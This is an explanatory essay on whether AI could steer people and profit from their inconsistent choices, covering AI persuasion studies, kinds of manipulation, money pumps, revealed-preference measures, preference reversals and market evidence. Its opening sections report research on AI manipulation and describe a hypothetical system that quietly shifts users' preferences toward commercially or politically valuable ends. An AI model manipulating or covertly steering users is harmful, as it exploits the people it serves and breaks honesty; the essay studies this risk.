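# Can highly capable AI steer people and extract value from their inconsistent choices?

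## What does it mean to steer someone, and to extract value from them?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The systems used are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce language from enormous quantities of text. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and campaigns, charities and shops all have reasons to want to influence those conversations. Psychologists and economists have also collected many cases in which people choose inconsistently, because what they want changes with how and when they are asked. This raises the worry that a machine that converses well could lead people into decisions that suit whoever runs it, and take more from them than sellers and swindlers do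 now.

Spelled out, the worry is an argument in four steps:

1. People's choices are inconsistent, and others can shift them.
2. A skilled counterpart can profit from that.
3. AI is such a counterpart, or will be.
4. Whatever has limited exploitation so far need not limit AI.

The least controversial part is that people choose inconsistently. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than workers who chose just after lunch. Their hunger when choosing seems to be no reason to want a different snack a week later.

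A seller can profit from a customer's inconsistent choices only if the seller knows which way the customer will err and has something to sell at that moment. Someone whose choices vary at random is a poor target because the seller can't predict their errors.

The claim about AI is less settled. Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversation, which suggests at least some skill. In an earlier review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) give reasons for doubt. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined persuasion, so a machine may add little to the best messages people already write, and messages on opposite sides of a question may cancel out.

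Fraud takes staff, and AI could help remove what Hackenburg and colleagues call the "historical bottleneck of limited human workers." Jones and Bergen add that models write cheaply and fast, that developers can test messages on large numbers of people and train on the responses, and that a model does not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that deter a human liar. The company behind a chatbot does have a reputation, however, so the reputational deterrent is missing mainly for operators with no reputation to lose.

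Even if all four steps are true, the sums involved could be small, so how much an AI could take matters as much as whether it could take anything.

### Kinds of influence

Steering someone means getting them to choose or believe what the influencer wants, by any means short of force. This includes both a doctor explaining a treatment and a con artist deceiving a victim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes kinds of steering by how they affect the person's reasoning.

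Rational persuasion is influence through relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine, and it works only if the evidence holds up. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion falls outside steering because it restricts by force what the person can do. An adviser who wants a client to buy a certain fund can lay out its fees and record, which is rational persuasion. He can also work up the client's fear of missing out and pretend that the offer ends tonight, which is manipulation. Inventing the record would be deception, and threatening the client would be coercion.

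Akbulut and colleagues also treat nudging as a separate category. A nudge changes how options are laid out, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level. Philosophers still disagree about when nudging counts as manipulation.

Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is in general. Most of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary cases. The trickery account has trouble with a teenager nagging for a phone, which seems manipulative even though the teenager hides nothing and need not lie. The account based on bypassing reason may wrongly include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which work on the feelings but do not obviously manipulate anyone. The definition changes what an evaluator would look for in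 a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, which seems to exclude an open guilt trip. The DeepMind team counts appeals to guilt among its eight manipulative cues, along with appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

A harder case is a chatbot that says only true things but chooses which ones to say, much as a competent salesperson routinely does. The customer can examine the reasons it gives but not the ones it leaves out. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and that seems right.

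Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the attempt to manipulate someone, which even if it fails disregards their ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their own interest. The researchers used the frequency of a model's manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The two measures were not reliably related, so counting manipulative cues in a transcript is a poor way to estimate how much someone lost from a conversation. The second measure is also limited because participants may have changed in response to a good argument, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it "persuasive efficacy".

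### The money pump

The money pump, from decision theory, is the clearest example of someone losing through their own inconsistency. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to a person with inconsistent preferences, that together guarantee them a loss.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of how a person could come to have such preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. They prefer less sugar when they taste no difference. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they like the sweeter cup better. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, this person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

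Suppose they start with A and will pay £1 for any swap they prefer. A trader offers C in exchange for A, and they pay £1. He then offers B for C, and they pay again. Finally, he offers A for B, and they pay a third time. They now have the cup they started with and are £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the process.

A person who looks ahead would not be caught by this version. They know that once they hold B, they will pay to go back to A. Taking B would therefore leave them with A and less money, which they like less than keeping C. So they stop after the first swap, having paid £1 for a cup they preferred to A.

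Gustafsson answers with sequences of offers that exploit even people who look ahead. In one, the trader first asks for a small fee to leave the person with A. If they refuse, he will offer B instead, and if they refuse that, C. The person reasons backwards. At the last stage they would take C over A, so at the stage before they would take B, since they prefer B to C. Refusing the fee therefore leads to B. If the fee is small enough, they prefer A minus the fee to B, so they pay it, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

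Gustafsson has to restrict the trader to show fairly that cyclic preferences are irrational. The victim must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. The victim's preferences must also stay fixed throughout. A real seller faces neither restriction, since he usually knows things the customer does not and may change what the customer wants partway through. He also doesn't need the customer to have cyclic preferences, because he can profit from a single overpriced sale. Whether anyone can money-pump real people in the strict sense is an empirical question, but even if no one can, people could still be exploited in other ways.

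### Which preference measures the loss?

Nobody can dispute the loss in the money pump, because the person ends up with the same cup and less money. In most bad bargains, the loss is less clear. Value extraction is a gain to the influencer that leaves the person worse off than they would have been with the choice they would have made if informed and after reflection. But if someone's preferences conflict, it is unclear which of them should be used to measure how much they lost.

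Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known experiment on coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others received the mug as a gift and then said what price they would sell it back for, and their median was $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is not a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

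Suppose a shop hands out mugs on free trial and charges $6 to keep one, and a customer's valuations before and after the trial match the two medians. If the customer pays, they lose $2.88 by their earlier valuation but gain $1.12 by their later one. The shop has exploited an inconsistency in either case, but only the first calculation shows extraction.

Some cases are easier to judge because the options differ only in price. In certain retail energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would say that these consumers wanted to pay more. Infante and colleagues accept that this can reasonably be called a mistake, because we can rank the options by price without knowing the customer's tastes. Evidence that people paid more for the same good is the firmest basis for a claim about extraction.

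For everything else, writers use one of several tests. One is what the person would have chosen if properly informed. In the strong version that Infante and colleagues take from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, the person also has full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Information settles many cases, such as hidden fees and false claims, but it doesn't help much with the worker who picked the Mars bar over an apple, because he already knew what both were.

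Another test is what the person would choose on reflection. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent whose consistent preferences would emerge if psychological errors were removed. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent, and people may have no settled preference about mugs. The objection is strong for matters of taste but much weaker for a pensioner who has bought a worthless investment, because almost any way of reflecting on that purchase gives the same answer.

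A third possibility is to wait and see whether the person regrets it. Jones and Bergen, drawing on earlier philosophical work, come close to this when they describe a manipulated person as feeling "played" and unable, looking back, to understand their own motives. Researchers can simply ask people about regret. But people also regret fair bets that went badly, and, as Jones and Bergen note, a manipulated person may be unaware of any change. The more completely an influencer has altered what someone wants, the less likely that person is to regret it.

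For that situation, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a different measure. It compares how a person's preferences develop under a given AI system with how they would have developed under a reference system, and proposes limits on both the total divergence and its speed. The concern is large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system, especially those that leave the person worse off, rather than change as such. This measure doesn't rely on the changed person to judge the change, but someone must choose the reference system, and the right choice varies with culture and stage of life.

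### Three routes to influence

An AI could get what its operator wants in at least three ways, and evidence for one says little about the others.

An AI could exploit a customer's errors of choice. The seller leaves the customer's beliefs and wants unchanged but arranges prices, defaults or the order of offers to profit from the customer's mistakes. A confusing tariff can do this without any conversation. The relevant evidence comes from choice experiments and from markets, where researchers can compare what people paid with what they could have paid.

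An AI could steer people by changing their beliefs or wants, which is what persuasion experiments test. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a comparable control, so that apart from chance the groups differ only in what they were exposed to. If average agreement with a policy afterwards is 60 on a 100-point scale in the persuasion group and 52 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 8 points.

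The control group's task matters a good deal when comparing such figures. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject, so they measured the full effect of a persuasive conversation. In the DeepMind study, the control group read cards slanted towards one side, so Akbulut and colleagues measured what the AI added to already slanted material. Neither design captures slow change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system that appears to serve a user's wishes while gradually moving them in commercially or politically valuable directions, which a fifteen-minute experiment would miss.

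The AI could also offer deals that the person has reason to accept. An assistant that knew what many people wanted could find trades that benefit both sides and keep a share of the gains for its operator. This is steering, because people do what the operator hoped they would, but it is not extraction as long as each of them ends up better off than they would have been by their own informed choice. A perfectly consistent person could accept such deals too, because they don't rely on inconsistent preferences. How much an AI could steer people this way depends on how many such deals exist, who keeps the gains, and whether people can take their business elsewhere.

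## How inconsistent are people's economic choices, and can a trader profit from it?

An operator who exploits people's errors of choice relies on errors they already make, so the size and regularity of those errors matter. Economists can measure inconsistency in money without deciding what people ought to want, because their test uses only what a person bought and what else they could have bought at the time.

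### Putting a price on inconsistency

A person's revealed preferences are the preferences we can infer from their choices at known prices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, because she could have bought the second and kept the change.

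The generalised axiom of revealed preference tests whether a shopper's choices ever run in a circle. She fails if her purchases reveal each basket in a chain to be at least as good as the next, yet she bought the last basket when the first was cheaper. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases passes this test if and only if some stable set of preferences could have produced it.

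Suppose coffee costs $2 a packet and tea costs $1. A shopper buys two coffees and one tea for $5, when one coffee and two teas would have cost $4. The next week the prices have switched, and so has she:

| Prices (coffee, tea) | Cost of 2 coffees, 1 tea | Cost of 1 coffee, 2 teas | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2, $1 | $5 | $4 | 2 coffees, 1 tea |
| $1, $2 | $4 | $5 | 1 coffee, 2 teas |

Each week she passes over the cheaper basket, which implies that she strictly prefers the one she buys. Her two choices therefore rank each basket above the other, and no stable tastes could produce that. If she had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, she would have got the same three packets of each for $8 instead of $10.

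Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure this waste with a money pump index. For each purchase in the circle, they take what the shopper paid and subtract what the next basket would have cost at the same prices. They add up these differences and divide by her total spending. Here the index is (1 + 1) / (5 + 5), or 20%.

The name comes from an imaginary trader who does the opposite of what she does. He buys each basket in the week when it costs $4 and sells it to her in the week when she would pay $5, making $2 for every $10 she spends.

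The older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on how far we would have to shrink the shopper's budget before the contradiction disappears. If we count only 80% of the $5 she spent, or $4, the rejected basket is no longer cheaper than her budget. Her score is therefore 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

The two measures can disagree because Afriat's index depends only on the link in the circle that is easiest to break. Suppose the rejected basket in the second week had cost $4.90 instead of $4. Shrinking the budget by 2% would then break the circle, so the efficiency score would rise to 0.98, which looks almost perfect. The money pump index would still be 11%, because it adds up both differences. Small differences in either number shouldn't be given much weight. Dembo, in a paper on measuring departures from rational choice, argues that Afriat's index and two other common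 ones lack basic statistical robustness.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount a trader could extract from someone as a useful measure of how far that person departs from maximising a stable utility function. It's a much worse forecast of what a trader would earn, because he would need to buy at the same shelf prices as the shopper, store the goods until the prices switched, and get her to buy from him instead of the shop. She would be no worse off, since she would pay him what she already pays the shop. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no position on whether real ones exist. The index measures how much money people waste, which limits what this kind of trade could earn.

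### Shoppers in a supermarket and savers in a panel

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the checkout records of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest between June 1991 and June 1993. They looked only at food, grouped purchases by brand and four-week period, and compared all 325 pairs of periods for each household. Of the 494 households, 396 failed the test at least once. The average index was about 6%, which they convert to $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

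The $12.80 loss applies only to the periods involved in a violation, not to every month. Households with any violations averaged about three violating pairs of shopping periods out of 325. Three pairs involve at most six periods, so a typical loss is something like $77 over two years, or less than a dollar a week.

Even that may be too high. The researchers used shelf prices, but customers paid a different price in about 14% of transactions, mostly because of coupons. When the researchers allowed for pricing errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, those errors could explain all of the violations. They had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before about 5% of the violations were too big to explain this way. They acknowledge that the statistical test leans towards finding people rational, so this doesn't prove that the households were consistent.

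The test is also easy to pass. When the researchers simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 failed, so a household could make many poor purchases and still pass.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found more inconsistency in an experiment with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each participant faced 25 problems. In each one, a line on the screen showed the ways they could divide points between two accounts. The line was sloped so that adding a point to one account meant giving up more or less than one point in the other. The computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal probability, and the participant kept only the points in that one. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 problems at random and paid the participant €0.25 for each point kept in it.

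The average efficiency score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory version, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the supermarket study, the average shortfall on Afriat's measure was between 2% and 3%. The supermarket and Dutch figures aren't directly comparable, because Echenique and colleagues average over a household's violations, whereas the Dutch score depends on a person's worst ones. But people may plausibly be more consistent when buying familiar groceries than in an abstract task involving risk.

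People can also be entirely consistent and still waste money. Someone who always puts every point into the first account passes the consistency test perfectly, even though half the time they are buying the more expensive points at the same odds. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's choices a mirror image with the two accounts swapped. This shouldn't lower the score of someone who treats equally likely accounts alike, but the average score fell to 0.733.

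Older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes about 3 points lower than people on high incomes. The differences in the supermarket data were in the same direction, but only those by income and household size were statistically significant.

The Dutch panel also recorded what each household owned. Choi and colleagues found that, among households with similar income, education and family structure, those where the person managing the money scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. The main estimate is based on 517 households and is fairly imprecise, but it hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for income from earlier years.

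They take this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions, which seems plausible. But we can't tell from this evidence who ended up with the missing money. A household can fall behind by saving too little or holding the wrong investments, and neither requires a trader who predicted the mistake and took the other side.

### Prices that contradict choices

Laboratory psychologists have found inconsistencies that are much easier to predict. The best known is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

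- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students later put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

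No money was at stake in that experiment, so the researchers ran another in which 14 students played the bets for real winnings. The students received long individual instructions and had three chances to answer each question. Reversals became less common but didn't go away. When students chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher about 56% of the time, compared with about 11% for the opposite contradiction. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical, so they ran their own version in 1979. They still found reversals after controlling for the explanations that would have made the results consistent with standard theory.

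Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds count for more. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) similarly traces most reversals to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize, rather than to circular preferences. This helps a trader, who can sell people the bets they overprice.

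How much people overvalue a bet depends on whether they are selling or buying it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for selling prices, they valued the long shots at $3.56 more than their average worth. When another group was asked for the most they would pay for a different set of bets, the average was close to what the bets were worth, and reversals were less frequent. Someone selling long shots therefore can't assume that customers will pay as much as they would ask if they owned the bets.

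If people start from whatever figure is in front of them, a figure unrelated to the product should change how much they value it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in 2003. In their best-known experiment, students considered whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that Ariely and his colleagues still found the effect when they collected the valuations in repeated markets.

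Later replications weakened this result, which would be alarming if it were reliable because any seller can show a customer a number. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found very weak effects on ordinary consumer goods and none on simple lotteries. Anchors may still matter more for things people have no idea how to price, such as antiques or legal advice. The original result is not a safe basis for estimating how much a seller could gain by showing customers arbitrary numbers.

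### How much of it is noise?

A person who answers the same question differently on different occasions may be unsure, careless, or in a different mood. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues raised this objection in 2011 to the evidence that people have intransitive preferences, which run in a circle like the coffee drinker's. Much of that evidence comes from pooling repeated choices, and pooling can produce a circle even if no one ever held circular preferences.

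Suppose a person's lunch preferences vary from day to day. On a third of days she ranks soup above salad above pasta, on another third salad above pasta above soup, and on the rest pasta above soup above salad. Over a few months, an experimenter would find that she picks soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup, each two times in three. Her combined choices look circular, but her ranking on any given day is consistent, so no trader could lead her through the full cycle that day.

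Noise doesn't easily explain preference reversals, though. If the students had merely been careless, the two kinds of contradiction should have been closer to equally common. The students also weren't close to indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic had them rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when students chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later contradicted themselves and 3.06 if they didn't.

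The evidence is more mixed when people see the bets played. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that stable preferences plus random error cannot account for people's answers when the gambles are hypothetical. When the experimenters played the gambles out, even without paying anyone, the pattern of answers changed and that simpler explanation became plausible again. The paper suggests that people use the outcomes to keep score.

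The distinction matters to a trader because systematic violations of transitivity should make it possible to turn someone into a money pump, as Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) note. But a customer whose choices are merely noisy isn't completely safe. If the woman with changing tastes were swapping tickets for a concert next month instead of lunches, she could pay a small fee each time her ranking changed and end up with the ticket she started with. The trader could leave the offer open without having to predict her mood, as long as making offers costs him little and she prefers the other ticket enough that day to pay the fee.

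### Pumping a student for 149 points

Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript in which Sarah Lichtenstein tries a money pump on a student who took part in their research. The student had chosen a safe bet (a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points) over a long shot (an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600) three times. Yet he priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein pointed out the contradiction and asked whether it bothered him. He said it was strange and didn't speak well of his reasoning, but he didn't want to change anything.

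So she proposed three trades. First, he would pay her 550 points, his stated price, for the long shot. Then he would swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred. Finally, she would buy the safe bet from him for 401 points, one more than his stated price. He agreed to each trade and ended with no bet and 149 points fewer than he started with.

Before the third trade, the student remarked that he was losing money, and he said afterwards that he had noticed "immediately". He also saw that she could repeat the process for as long as he kept to his answers, but he couldn't work out which answer to give up. He thought that he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that cutting its price to 399 would misstate its value "just to make myself look rational".

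All of Lichtenstein's 149-point profit came from the first trade. The long shot is worth 385 points on average and the safe bet 386, so the student lost about 165 points by paying 550 for the long shot. The swap made almost no difference, and Lichtenstein gave back about 15 points when she paid 401 for the safe bet. A trader who sold him the long shot and stopped there would have made slightly more on average, but with some risk. The remaining trades make the profit certain, but they also make the contradiction visible. That is useful in a psychology interview but unhelpful to a trader who wants the student's money.

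The interview probably also overstates how well the pump works. In the researchers' real-money experiment, students named selling prices for the same pair of bets, but Lichtenstein used the 550 as a buying price. The student agreed that this was reasonable, but he was talking to a persistent experimenter and might have hesitated to pay that much at a ticket booth.

### Do people learn?

Economists soon tried the same thing on groups. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early study of reversals and trades designed to exploit them. The clearest results come from *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990), which Loomes and colleagues describe. Participants whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them had to make a cycle of losing trades. They quickly learned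 to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new pairs of bets.

In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren's *Rationality spillovers* (2001), the lesson also carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, according to Loomes and colleagues. They report that it worked mainly by lowering what people said the long shots were worth. A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren got similar effects just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without any real losses.

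These experiments show that people can learn from a money pump, but under conditions that make learning unusually easy. Loomes and colleagues point out that participants' losses are obvious and come within minutes of the answers that caused them. They think such open pumping is usually found in ordinary life only in confidence tricks, and that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, are more likely than consistent preferences to protect people from these. That fits the case of the student, who could see how to leave the game long before he understood what was wrong with his prices.

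People learn less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues work through what a bidder can learn in a repeated auction. If she bids too much and wins at a price above what the item is worth to her, she has reason to bid less next time. But if someone else wins, or she wins at a price she is happy with anyway, she sees no sign that she made a mistake. So people learn from experience to correct an error only when it costs them something and they can see the cost.

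Still, people who trade a lot seem to be more consistent. In 2003 John List studied the gap between buying and selling prices, the same gap that appeared with the coffee mugs, in the market for sports cards. Loomes and colleagues report that he found it was smallest among the most experienced traders.

This could be because trading teaches consistency, or because inconsistent people lose money and stop trading. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) tried to separate the two by giving market experience to some of more than 380 participants aged 6 to 18, then testing their choices for consistency. *The Market*, also by List and Millimet and based on more than 800 participants, concludes that market experience does promote consistent preferences.

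However, Loomes and colleagues report that List also found some professional dealers making the mistake of valuing a larger set of goods less than a smaller set contained within it.

What looks like learning can also be drift towards the last price people saw, which Loomes and colleagues call shaping. The clearest evidence they cite is an experiment on mugs by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler. In one kind of repeated auction, with ten bidders, the second-highest bid or the second-lowest offer to sell set the price. Buyers raised their bids and sellers lowered their demands, so the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as it should if experience were correcting mistakes. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest offer set the price instead, buyers bid less over time and sellers asked for more, so the gap grew. In at least one of the auctions, then, experience did not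 bring out people's true value for a mug.

Loomes and colleagues then ran an experiment that controlled for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not. An earlier auction experiment by James Cox and David Grether had found that reversals became less frequent, though people's asking prices also followed the prices they had just seen. So the evidence that ordinary market experience corrects the overpricing of long shots is weak. If people's valuations follow the prices they see, whoever controls those prices has some influence over what people will pay next, which is a more troubling possibility than a money pump.

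### Would people notice?

A common reply to money-pump arguments is that a person might go through the cycle of trades once or twice, but would then catch on and stop. The student in the interview and Chu and Chu's participants, who learned within a session, support this. A trader who relies on repeating the same cycle with the same person will not get many rounds.

The usual answer is that no single trader needs to make more than one trade. If many traders know about the inconsistency, each can make one of the trades, perhaps years apart, and the victim never sees that they form a cycle. The laboratory evidence can't rule this out, because people there learned from losses that were quick and obvious. A loss spread over several years and a dozen strangers would be slower and harder to notice.

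But splitting the trades among several traders works better for some inconsistencies than others. Three different traders could each make a pound from the coffee drinker, so all three would be willing to trade. If the student's three trades were split between three strangers, the first would sell him the long shot for 550 points and make about 165. The second would swap the safe bet for the long shot and gain almost nothing. The third would buy the safe bet for slightly more than it is worth and lose about 15 points. The second and third would take part only if the first paid them, and he has no reason to, since he already has the money.

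The circle of traders therefore amounts to many people selling long-shot bets at inflated prices. They needn't coordinate or know anything about one another, and their customers never return to where they started, so the loss never becomes obvious. The many-traders answer adds to this only if people have strict preferences that run in a circle, stay that way for years, and are strong enough that people will pay for each swap. Given the noise objection and what Tversky and colleagues found about reversals, there is little evidence that people have such preferences.

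Money-pump arguments also rest on disputable assumptions about how a person would trade. The philosopher Adam Bales examines these arguments in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which is about how advanced AI systems would choose, though the logic also applies to people. He finds that some departures from textbook rationality don't expose a person to a guaranteed loss. One example is a person who will pay a penny to avoid a risk of some bad outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. An insurance seller might profit from her, but she gets something she wants for each penny, and no sequence of sales guarantees that she ends up worse off.

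Another doubtful assumption is that people treat each offer as if it were the first. Suppose a woman has a concert ticket and can't decide whether she would rather have a restaurant voucter. A trader offers to swap, and she agrees. Later he offers her a ticket to the same concert, with a slightly worse seat, in return for the voucher. If she still can't decide between the concert and the restaurant, she may agree again and end up with a worse seat than she started with.

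She can prevent this by never accepting anything she likes less than something she has already given up or turned down. She can follow this rule without deciding between concerts and restaurants, and it works just as well when the second offer comes from a stranger. But she has to remember the first seat, and a patient trader might count on her forgetting it.

Such a rule does not help someone who pays 550 points for a bet worth 385, because he has not turned down anything better or traded his way back to where he started. To see that he is overpaying, he would have to work out the odds or compare another seller's price.

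## What do market outcomes show about how exploitable people are?

If people choose as inconsistently as the experiments suggest, it is puzzling that most of them keep most of their money. Perhaps they are hard to exploit because they ignore strangers, compare prices and stop trading when they notice a loss. Or perhaps exploiting them has been too expensive or too risky for anyone to find out how far it could go. Those habits should still protect people against a cheaper and more skilful seller, but the expense and risk might not.

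Both explanations predict that most people lose little today, so market outcomes can't directly show which is right. They can show how much sellers take when exploiting a mistake is cheap and legal, and what stops sellers from taking more.

### Paying for a gym and staying at home

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $12 a visit, buy a ten-visit pass for $100, or join for a monthly fee of up to $85. Members who paid more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. Four in five would have spent less by paying per visit. On average, these members could have saved about $600 of the $1,400 they paid.

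Gym members overestimated how often they would go, rather than miscalculating the price per visit. When asked, they predicted 9.5 visits a month, and at that rate even the $85 fee works out at less than $9 a visit. They actually went 4.17 times a month on average. Monthly members also paid more than annual members for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year.

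DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency. They accept that pressure from the clubs' sales staff could explain most of their findings. Some members may instead have chosen a flat fee so that the cost of a visit would never be an excuse to stay at home. That could explain the high price per visit, but not why members expected to come more than twice as often as they did.

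The $600 is fairly good evidence of value extraction, because the club sold the same visits for less at the same desk. But it applies only to the 14% of the sample who paid full price. Half of all members joined through an employer, and many of them paid between $19 and $65 a month themselves. Across the three clubs, the average member had paid $512 in total by the time they left or the study ended.

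The clubs showed every new member the same menu of contracts, and over-optimistic members picked the one that cost them more. The clubs didn't need to know who would stop coming. A seller can therefore profit from a common mistake without learning anything about the individual customer.

### When competition protects people

A rival could try to win customers away from a seller who profits from their mistakes. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, show that competition protects consumers from many forms of exploitation, even if their preferences change over time and they are wrong about how they will behave later.

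Suppose a woman has £3,000 to spend this month, £2,000 next month and £1,000 the month after. She always gives the current month twice the weight of any later one. Her satisfaction with a month is the logarithm of what she spends in it, so each extra pound matters less to her the more she is already spending that month. In the first month, she wants to spend the same amount in the second and third months, but when the second month arrives, she wants to spend twice as much in it as in the third.

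If there is only one trader, he can profit from this change of mind. He first offers her a plan that gives her equal amounts in the last two months but is worth about £170 less in total. She likes it just as much as what she had, so a penny more would persuade her to accept. A month later, he offers to move some of her money forward again and keeps about another £160.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
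|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 |
| One trader, first swap | £2,910 | £1,460 | £1,460 | £5,830 |
| One trader, second swap | £2,910 | £1,840 | £920 | £5,670 |
| Competing traders, first swap | £3,000 | £1,500 | £1,500 | £6,000 |
| Competing traders, second swap | £3,000 | £2,000 | £1,000 | £6,000 |

A customer who keeps changing her mind and coming back to her first choice ends up with less money in every month than she started with if she deals with only one trader. If several traders compete, any trader who tries to keep £170 will lose her business to one who would settle for £100, and they will keep undercutting each other until they are swapping pound for pound. She still changes her mind, but it costs her nothing.

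Like the coffee drinker, she could also protect herself by looking ahead, if she knew in the first month that she would undo the plan in the second. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, people are likely to lose money this way only if they misjudge their future behaviour. If each swap had a £10 fee, the woman would lose £20 even with competing traders. But if the fee only covered the cost of making the swap, nobody would profit from her inconsistency.

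In this model, competition prevents a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she began, but it doesn't make her spend her money wisely. This protection works only if she can see what each trader charges, and sellers have ways to hide their prices.

### Why rivals may not warn customers

Many products have one price that customers see when they choose and another that they pay later, such as the price of ink for a printer. In a 2006 paper on what they call shrouded attributes, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why an honest competitor might not do well by warning people about the second price.

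Suppose a hotel room costs £100 to provide. Half the guests don't think about the minibar when they book, and the hotel makes £40 from each of them on extras. The other half think ahead and bring their own snacks, an inconvenience they would pay £5 to avoid. Competing hotels will cut the price of a room to £80, because their average profit of £20 per guest on extras covers the loss on the room.

Now a new hotel charges £100 for a room, sells its extras at cost, and advertises that guests elsewhere really pay £120. A guest who had never thought about the minibar realises the advertisement is right. But his best option is now to book an £80 room at another hotel and bring his own snacks, for a total of £85, so the new hotel has paid for an advertisement that sends customers to its rivals.

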